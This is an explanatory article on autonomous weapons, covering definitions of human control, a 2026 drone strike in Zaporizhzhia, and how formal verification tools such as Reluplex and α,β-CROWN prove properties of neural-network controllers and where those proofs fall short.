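# Verifying autonomous weapons, and hard limits on what they may do without human re-authorisation

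## What an autonomous weapon is, and two ways to make one safe

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it covers both a landmine and a drone with a camera and image-recognition software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radio signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of object, such as the radar signature of one class of vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The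 weapon may do this matching with artificial intelligence or with something as simple as a pressure plate.

Two familiar weapons fall outside the definition. An operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video and decides when to fire. Software may fly the route, but autonomous navigation alone does not meet the ICRC's definition. A guided missile may fly to its target unaided, but a person chose that target before launch. The engineering difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be slight. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) compared two weapons that home in on radar emissions and could have identical sensors and targeting software. He classed the HARM missile as semi-autonomous because a person fires it at a particular radar, and the Harpy as autonomous because it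 loiters over a wide area and attacks a radar that it finds there.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. However, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that the US military's policy directive uses almost the same words as the ICRC to define it.

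### Three kinds of human control

Scharre sorts human control by a practical question: how long can a failing machine carry on before a person corrects it?

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. A computer that requires confirmation before deleting a file works this way. So do the "sentry" guns that some countries have placed on their borders. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), these guns find and select human targets by themselves but cannot fire until a person verifies the target and gives permission. Because a person approves every target, a sentry gun in this mode is not an autonomous weapon.

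In supervised operation, the machine carries on unless a person halts it. An everyday example is a self-driving car with an attentive driver at the wheel. A military example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches and can cancel the attack. How well supervision works depends on how much time the person has to intervene. Scharre writes that the steering wheel gives an inattentive driver at highway speed in dense traffic merely "the illusion of control". The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

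In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch the machine and step in soon enough. A household thermostat runs this way while its owner is out, and the owner finds out whether it worked properly after coming home. The Harpy, a weapon that searches an area for a radar, operates the same way.

Soldiers and officials call these arrangements human in, on and out of the loop. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and that how much control people really have depends on how a force deploys the system as well as on its design. Likewise, if the owner of Scharre's thermostat can check and change it from a phone, it is supervised only while the owner is looking.

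### Weapons in use in 2026

Autonomous weapons of the older sort are common and mostly defensive. In a 2017 survey cited by the ICRC, Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition. Armed forces have typically used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator supervising. As of 2019, according to the ICRC, no autonomous weapon in use attacked people without human authorisation.

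The war in Ukraine has probably made that statement out of date. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Analysts have also taken apart recovered Russian V2U attack drones, which carry a small computer for recognising and selecting targets. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that variants from late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need.

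In the best-documented single case, on 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. The drones had no radio link to the operators. The software of one drone chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks, but the drone struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people sheltering nearby. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they found a commercial Nvidia computer, unencrypted code listing the categories of object the drone was to recognise and attack, and no control antennas. These findings are good evidence of what the drone could do, but what its software did in the last seconds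 is inferred.

People who accept those facts still classify the strike differently. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon treats it as a less complete form of autonomy, because people had selected the station as the target area and the software picked only the aim point. The classification depends on what the operators meant to hit. If they meant to hit the station itself, the drone resembles a guided missile that refines its aim in the last few metres. It was an autonomous weapon if they meant to hit whatever tank the software found there, which is how Hindustan Times reads the evidence.

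Nobody outside the two armies has a reliable count of such drones. Salon estimates that only a small percentage of the millions of drones in use have any AI function, including those that just follow a target a person has chosen. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but that a human decides whether to use the technology, so the figure does not measure the growth of autonomous weapons. Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack. This will be hard for outsiders to determine, because a remote-controlled weapon and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. The ICRC warned in 2019 that an upgrade could turn the first into the second.

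### Hand-written and learned control

Every autonomous weapon runs a loop in which it takes in sensor readings, processes them, and acts. In hand-written control, engineers write the processing step as explicit rules, such as "if a signal arrives at this frequency with this pulse pattern, turn towards it". Another engineer can read the rule and see what will trigger it. When the ICRC surveyed the field in 2019, most existing autonomous weapons used simple rules of this kind.

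A learned controller instead gets its rules from examples. Engineers show labelled examples to a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes the numbers until the network's answers match the labels. Developers of self-targeting drones typically use thousands of images to teach broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Nobody writes a rule for what a truck looks like, so the network's rule exists only in its numbers, where it is hard to interpret.

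Such a network can make strange mistakes. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave image classifiers pictures that look to a person like static or wavy lines. The classifiers labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The same networks were about as good as people at recognising ordinary pictures. Scharre was worried less by the mistakes themselves than by the fact that a human operator would have no way to guess where they would occur.

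A weapon can use machine learning for several tasks. The drones from Ukraine use it mainly to recognise targets. It can also be used for steering, where a network turns camera images and speed readings into motor commands, often after long trial and error in a simulator. Or it can be used to plan which target to attack first, what route to take, and how a group of drones should divide the work. A single weapon may combine learned software with hand-written rules. For example, a learned recogniser might identify a truck with 94 per cent confidence, and a hand-written rule would determine whether that is enough to fire.

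It also matters whether the network keeps learning in service. Developers can train a network, freeze it and load the same version into every drone, so that test results from one copy apply to all of them, as does any flaw in the network. If the network keeps adjusting itself in service, the controller that carries out an attack will differ somewhat from the one engineers tested. The ICRC singles out weapons whose functioning changes after activation as potentially indiscriminate by nature, because users cannot predict or explain what these weapons will do.

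### Verification, validation, proof and testing

Before anyone can call a weapon's behaviour correct, someone has to write a specification, which states exactly what the system must always or never do. Verification means showing that the system meets the specification. Validation means showing that the specification, and the system built to it, are right for how the weapon will actually be used.

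A landmine can pass verification and still fail validation. If its specification is to explode whenever more than a certain weight presses on it, and it does so every time, verification has succeeded. But weight does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and checking the mine against its specification would not reveal that problem. Mines of this sort harmed so many civilians that states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. The Zaporizhzhia drone's flight raises both kinds of problem. When the drone failed to clear a building on the way to its target, it presumably failed to meet its makers' specification. Whether "find a propane tank and hit it" was an acceptable instruction for a petrol station in a city is a matter for validation, and would have been even if the drone had flown perfectly.

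Engineers can verify a system by testing or by proof. Testing means running the system in chosen situations and checking the results, but it doesn't show what happens in other situations. A small greyscale picture, 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades each, can take about 10^24,082 different forms, and a camera on a moving drone delivers many pictures a second. Hand-written software has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to figures that Scharre cites, rigorous testing has in some cases reduced the error rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, they suffered total computer failure on crossing the international date line, which everyone knew about but no test had included.

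Proof, or formal verification, uses a mathematical argument to show that a rule holds in every case a model covers. For example, the rule might be that a weapon never fires outside a given rectangle on the map. If the code can fire the weapon only after checking its position, a short argument can prove the rule for every position, including those nobody tested. But the proof relies on the position the software records, so an enemy who feeds the weapon false navigation signals can make it fire outside the rectangle even though the proof is still valid.

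Governments are moving towards some requirement of this sort but have not decided how strict it should be. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a United Nations expert group's draft text of July 2026 calls for testing in realistic and variable environments and for targeting functions that are "adequately" predictable and reliable.

### The argument for hard limits

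There are, then, two ways to make an autonomous weapon safe. Its developers can try to show that the controller behaves correctly. Or they can restrict what any controller, good or bad, is able to do before a person has to step in. The case for the second approach has four premises, the last of which is really its conclusion:

1. When an autonomous weapon fails, it can kill people whom its operators did not intend to attack.
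2. Nobody can show that a learned controller is foolproof.
3. Designers can put a bound on the harm without knowing how the controller will fail.
4. Designers should therefore bound the weapon, and a person should have to renew its permission to continue.

All of these are disputed, including the first. A failing weapon can kill, but soldiers also make fatal mistakes, and some commit atrocities. Defenders of autonomy can point out that autopilots made flying safer, and argue that autonomous weapons should be judged against human error. Scharre accepts that machines may do better under normal conditions, but he worries about what happens after a failure. An operator who approves each attack can stop after the first bad one, whereas an autonomous weapon may keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software may be failing in the same way. Autonomy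 could therefore reduce a force's mistakes on average while making its worst failures far more harmful.

The second premise faces two opposite objections. Some researchers do prove properties of learned controllers, which suggests that "nobody can" is too strong. Others would say that hand-written software is not foolproof either, so if the premise counts against learning, it also counts against nearly all modern weapons. The space shuttle is a partial exception, because NASA's engineers brought its roughly 500,000 lines of code to zero errors by a very laborious process. Scharre himself rejects the blanket claim that complex autonomous systems are unpredictable. He argues that many behave predictably under most conditions, but that nobody can confidently establish how they behave under all conditions. The premise is most plausible if "foolproof" is taken literally, to cover all conditions.

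The third premise is appealing because a weapon with an empty magazine can't fire, whatever has gone wrong in its software. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it or it stops. Even when that harm is bounded, the bound can be high. The Zaporizhzhia drone could attack only once, which amounts to an ammunition cap of one, and three people died. A cap on the number of attacks doesn't make any single attack less destructive, and six drones capped at one attack each can still make six attacks.

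The dispute over the fourth premise is as much about war as about engineering. Renewing permission is a looser control than the sentry gun's, because the person lets the weapon carry on without approving any particular target. It still requires a working link and someone with the time and attention to decide. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link. The drones at Zaporizhzhia never had a link. Semafor also reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." The ICRC draws the opposite lesson from the same war, and wants binding limits on how long, how widely and on what scale such weapons operate. Someone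 can accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth if weapons that stop to wait for permission would cause more deaths than they prevent.

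## How a learned controller can be proved correct

Researchers can apply formal verification to learned controllers as well as to hand-written code. A proof about a neural network shows that every input in a stated set, which may be infinite, produces an output in a stated set.

Suppose a network steers a drone. The input set might be every position within 50 metres of the edge of the permitted area, at every speed up to 30 metres per second. The output set might be every command that turns the drone back inside. An engineer has to define both sets in numbers, which is practical for the edge of an area but much less practical for a lawful target. A verification tool then searches for a proof that every input in the first set produces an output in the second. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in the first set whose output is outside the second, or it may run out of time.

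These proofs are possible because a frozen network is a long piece of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up, and puts the sum through a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, or max(0, z), leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" if it is negative. When the set of units that are on is fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula, and the largest value of a linear formula over a range is easy to find. However, different inputs switch on different units.

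### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which can be any number from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The claim to prove is that y is never more than 3.

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Since x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h2. Adding the two upper limits gives y at most 4, so intervals can't prove the claim. They don't refute it either, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1 and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so y never actually reaches 4.

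Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. Each unit is either on or off, which makes four cases, and y has a simple formula in each.

| Units that are on | Formula for y | Upper limit of y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls under one of these cases, so y is never more than 2 and the claim is true.

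Another option is to split the inputs instead of the units. If x2 is between 0 and 1, then x1 − x2 is at most 1, so intervals give h1 at most 2, h2 at most 1 and y at most 3. The half where x2 is between −1 and 0 gives the same limit, with the two units swapped. Two pieces are therefore enough to prove the claim, and cutting the range of x2 into four pieces lowers the limit to 2.5. This works well for a network with few inputs, since halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 pieces. But a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs, and halving the range of each would make 2^8,112 pieces.

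### Why the number of cases explodes

Each unit can be on or off, so adding a unit can double the number of combinations. A network with n units can therefore have up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Many of these never occur, because no input produces them, but a tool still has to determine which ones.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that probably no method can avoid this kind of growth for every network. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks for a choice of true and false that satisfies all of them. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can check the clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one term is true and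 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results, so for a puzzle with n clauses it can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for all networks would therefore also give a fast method for all such puzzles, and for many other problems for which nobody has found one in decades.

The proof also shows that one counterexample is enough to refute a false claim about a network, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once. But nobody has found a comparably short form of evidence that exists for every true claim.

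However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many large problems can be solved in practice. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, includes 100 networks that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 in the latest round, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

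### Solvers and bounds

Practical tools try to check as few cases as possible. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built, looks for counterexamples to a claim. To prove that y is never more than 3, it searches for an input that makes y more than 3. If it rules out every such input, the claim holds.

The search builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits. Simplex can't handle the kink in a ReLU, so Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile it keeps narrowing the possible range of each variable. If the sum going into a unit can no longer be negative, the unit must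 be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that they had to split only about a tenth of the units, because the narrower ranges settled the rest. They also tested five existing solvers on eight simple problems about aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours. The best solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight.

The leading tools now rely more on bound propagation, which computes limits, layer by layer, on what each unit in the network can output. Interval arithmetic is the crudest version. A better version uses straight lines as limits. In the worked example, the sum z going into each unit lies between −2 and 2, and over that range max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. So h1 is at most (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, and h2 is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x2, so y is at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This proves the claim without any splits, because the lines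 preserve both units' dependence on x2.

Proving a tighter claim, such as y being at most 2.5, does require splitting. If h1 is off, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so the claim holds. If h1 is on, the line for h2 still gives a limit of 3, so the tool splits h2 as well and gets two exact formulas, neither of which exceeds 2. The tool has then checked three cases instead of four. This method, called branch and bound, starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits only where they are too loose. In a network with thousands of units, it can avoid checking nearly all of the cases.

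The tool α,β-CROWN uses this strategy on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of some of its lines to tighten the bounds. It won VNN-COMP in 2026. It also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a system that issues turning instructions to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the instructions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other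 aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible instructions (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that couldn't rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. Two of the properties require that the network never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks the researchers tried. The 171 checks they reported across the ten properties produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. Some proofs were very slow, and one property of a single network took 50 hours.

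All but one of the counterexamples concerned a property about distant, slow aircraft, for which "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score. The researchers investigated and judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous instruction, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to turn again. The fault was in the specification, which is a problem of validation. The remaining counterexample exposed a real error, an input for which a network's output did not match the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the researchers said that retraining would address it.

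These checks are now close to routine. VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 of them, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most of them. The 186 include a property that Reluplex failed to settle in 2017.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single instruction at a single moment, so proving all ten does not prove that the aircraft will not collide. A proof that two aircraft stay apart must also account for how they move.

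### Proofs about the controller and the vehicle together

Reachability analysis does this by tracking all the states a vehicle might be in, step by step. The tool starts with a set of states, such as every position and speed within some range, and computes limits on the commands the network can give from those states. It then applies those commands to a model of how the vehicle moves to find the set of states possible one step later, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the modelled vehicle stays out of that region for the whole period analysed. The developers of CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, give the example of a network that drives a car and has to keep a safe distance.

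Loose bounds do more harm here than in a single check, because each step starts from the overestimate of the last. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre to either side of its path, and a small network corrects half the error at each step. After ten steps the real error is at most about a millimetre. But a tool that uses intervals would combine an error between −1 and 1 with a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and calculate a new error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its bound would be almost 58 metres. To avoid this, tools represent the possible states with shapes such as zonotopes and star sets, which preserve the connection between the error and the correction, as the lines did in the worked example.

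Reachability analysis usually covers a limited period, whereas a certificate can cover all future time. A certificate is a function of the vehicle's state that lets one prove something about every step at once. One type, a Lyapunov function, decreases at each step until the vehicle reaches its intended state. In the example of the vehicle and its path, the square of the error is a Lyapunov function, because each step halves the error, whatever its size, and so cuts its square to a quarter. This proves that the vehicle settles on the path, without anyone having to trace its movements. Another type, a barrier certificate, marks out a region of safe states. One then proves that the vehicle starts inside the region and that no step from inside leads outside.

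*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a barrier, in which a car approaches a stop sign. The car is safe as long as its braking distance is no longer than the distance to the sign, so the controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can gain 3 metres per second of speed each second or lose 5 by braking, and makes a new decision every second. If it accelerates for one second, it covers 11.5 metres and reaches 13 metres per second, then needs another 16.9 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if it has at least 28.4 metres left. Engineers can give a computer-checked proof that a car following this rule never passes the sign. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses between the permitted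 actions, so the controller can be a neural network, provided that something enforces the rule at run time.

Fulton and colleagues note that such proofs assume that the system knows where the relevant objects are, that the designer knows what every vehicle might do, and that the model of motion is accurate. The example takes the stop sign's position as given, but a real car has to find the sign in a camera image.

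Certificates for more complicated vehicles are hard to devise by hand, so researchers now train a second neural network to act as the certificate and check it with a verification tool. One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 involved a network that controls a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in a two-dimensional model. Tools had to prove, for various regions of states, that a learned Lyapunov function guarantees stability. Two tools settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The problems approximated the quadrotor's physics with a small neural network, so the proofs are about that approximation. In another set, the certificates had to be valid across the entire range of states, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers controllers in a loop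 with a vehicle.

These methods are getting faster. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN said in 2025 that a new way of discarding cases had more than halved the running time for Lyapunov problems.

Certificates can prove some properties even of networks that keep learning after activation. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes many controllers that adjust their own weights as they run. Their designers used Lyapunov functions to prove that the difference between the desired and the actual path stays small. The proofs rely on assumptions about the machine, for example that its behaviour changes smoothly, and they cover only how well it follows a path.

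### What the tools could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Each tool gets the same networks and properties and runs on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 30 sets with 3,618 problems, and 13 tools took part.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), where "settled" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample in time. It might not settle the same share of an engineer's questions, because the teams that build the tools propose many of the problems and vote on which ones belong in the main track. Some of the problems are also fairly easy, since a deliberately simple baseline tool settled 1,551 of them. The results for individual sets of problems are more informative. The table shows some that Ladner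 and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | System stays within safe states | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Right instruction in a given situation | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Estimate stays in range and moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
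| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after slight changes to the image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after slight changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Same label after slight changes | 18 of 18 |

Other sets included properties of networks that classify malware, recognise medical questions put to a chatbot, and predict power flows in an electricity grid.

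The VGG-16 result shows that a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. VGG-16 is a full-sized image classifier with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. How much the input may vary matters at least as much as size. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change.

### How this compares with machine vision

The proofs about ACAS Xu cover large regions of the sky. By contrast, nearly all the proofs about image networks are about robustness. They show that the network's label for one particular picture stays the same when the picture changes slightly.

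The permitted changes are very small. For the vision transformers, each pixel could change by one brightness step out of 255. In another set of problems, which involved a moving camera, the tools settled 99 out of 100, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a drone flying at 30 metres per second moves about a metre between two frames of ordinary video.

The networks are often simplified as well. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. An object detector based on YOLO, a widely used design, had a much smaller core than the original and processed images of 52 by 52 pixels. A modest camera image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than a hundred times as many pixels.

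Some developers train image networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. In one case, the proofs had to cover changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel. The network labelled 57 per cent of the tiny test images correctly, and a tool could prove robustness for 35 per cent. With changes of up to 2 steps, the figures were 84 and 66 per cent. These were among the best results available.

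Networks without such training can do much worse. VNN-COMP included 45 robustness claims about three networks that recognise traffic signs. Two of the networks correctly classified more than 95 per cent of German test signs. α,β-CROWN showed that the networks were fragile by finding counterexamples to 36 of the claims, and no tool proved any of the 45.

A camera-based controller can be checked as if it had only a few inputs. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The two networks joined together had only four inputs, instead of one for every pixel. Nine tools settled all 60 problems about the combined network, with 59 proofs. But these proofs apply to a real taxiway only if the generated images include everything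 the real camera might see.

Fulton and colleagues describe a gap between tools that analyse vehicles and tools that analyse image networks. The vehicle tools work well with models of perhaps 10 to 15 equations and can prove things about behaviour over time. The image tools can handle thousands of inputs, but they treat each picture separately. Verifying a weapon that recognises a moving vehicle over many frames and steers towards it would require both abilities.

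### Can one trust the proofs?

A computer-generated proof can be wrong if the program that produced it is faulty. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the previous year's runner-up, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a set of problems that its own developers had designed with hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, even though its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

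Such errors are hard to detect when no tool can find a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool. Its results may be correct, but the people who made this set had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so false claims of proof would be hard to catch. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

Rounding can also make a verifier's answer wrong, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round them off. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee its answers. Tools still gave conflicting answers in 2026. On 50 problems about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample.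 The organisers penalised nobody, presumably because the answer depended on a tiny difference in rounding.

The organisers' long-term solution is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer can get some protection by running several independent tools. On the ACAS Xu networks, three such tools reported the same number of proofs and counterexamples.

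In an autonomous weapon, steering is therefore much easier to verify than target recognition. A network that turns a few measurements into steering commands can be as small as the ones in ACAS Xu, and engineers can prove exact statements about such a network for every input in a wide range. Existing proofs for camera-based recognisers cover only slight changes to particular pictures, and Xiang and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify every part of an autonomous system.

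## What such a proof leaves out

Suppose engineers have proved that an armed drone's steering network always turns it back before the edge of a permitted area. The proof covers a stated range of inputs, a model of how the drone moves, and one fixed set of network weights. If the inputs fall outside that range, the drone moves differently from the model, or the weights change, the drone can leave the area. Even inside the area, it can attack the wrong people, because the proof covers only steering.

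### Rules that nobody can state exactly

The rule about the area is easy to write down. For a rectangle of 5 by 3 kilometres, the drone's coordinates in metres must satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ 5,000 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 3,000 at every moment.

Lawful targets are much harder to specify. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British non-profit, explains that the law of armed conflict defines civilians as everyone who is not a combatant. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who carries a crate of ammunition to a machine gun is therefore a lawful target until he stops, but one who carries a crate of tomatoes past the same gun is not. The two may look identical to a camera, and if they do, no rule that depends on the image alone can be right about both.

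Lawyers have not fully settled the boundary either. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers civilians who launch AI systems to carry out cyber operations. It concludes that part of the current test for direct participation cannot work without some measure of how much the person decided at launch.

Objects can change status too, as when a school becomes a military objective because soldiers fire from it. The ICRC (2026) warns that such cases depend on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that do not suit generalised target profiles, and that a person's status can change rapidly just before a strike.

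Soldiers also may not attack anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. People signal surrender with white flags, raised hands or radio messages, but a soldier with raised hands may only be climbing a wall. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) regards recognising surrender as a hard problem for robots, but he does not think it rules out every autonomous weapon. A target has hardly any opportunity to surrender to a weapon that hits soon after launch, so his objection applies mainly to weapons that operate for long periods.

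An attack is disproportionate if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage depends on facts that a camera cannot record. Destroying a truck may matter a great deal on the morning of an offensive and little a week later.

Developers use labelled examples instead of a definition, which helps explain why most proofs about image networks concern robustness. Engineers can prove robustness without defining a truck, but if the picture's label is wrong, they have proved that the network is consistently wrong. Fulton and colleagues suggest other properties that would matter for a moving vehicle, for example that an object still exists when something briefly hides it. Checking these properties would require better tools.

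Leaving the legal judgement to a commander partly solves this problem. The ICRC stresses that the people who use a weapon must comply with the law, not the weapon itself. A commander who knows that an area contains no civilians can send a weapon to attack any radar there that emits a particular signal, and "attack only sources of this signal" is close to an exact specification. But the area must then stay free of civilians for as long as the weapon is searching. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons more broadly, as a step towards less brutal warfare "despite their very real limitations". This defence compares them with other ways of fighting, so it could hold even for a weapon that nobody can verify.

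### Images unlike the ones in the proof

A robustness proof covers one picture and its close neighbours. If each pixel in a 100-by-100 greyscale picture can stay the same or get one brightness step lighter or darker, the proof covers up to 3^10,000 pictures, or about 10^4,771. There are about 10^24,082 possible pictures of that size, so covering them all would take at least 10^19,311 such proofs. The proofs ought to cover the pictures a camera might record over a battlefield, but nobody can say exactly which those are, even though most of the possible pictures can be ruled out because they look like static.

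Networks often do badly on unfamiliar pictures. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as brittle because its performance can fall sharply outside the conditions of its training data, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. In one of its scenarios, a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Testing can make the problem worse. If developers train a network on pictures from many climates but test and adjust it only in Europe, they may gradually fit it to Europe and make it less accurate elsewhere.

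Verification researchers can handle some perception errors without defining what a picture shows. They use a "perception contract", which states how wrong the camera's estimate may be. The car in the earlier example approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second and may accelerate only if it has at least 28.4 metres left. If the contract allows an error of up to 3 metres, an engineer can prove that the car stays safe by accelerating only when the estimated distance is at least 31.4 metres. But if fog increases the error to 5 metres, the car could accelerate at an estimate of 31.5 metres when the sign is only 26.5 metres away, and stop 1.9 metres past it.

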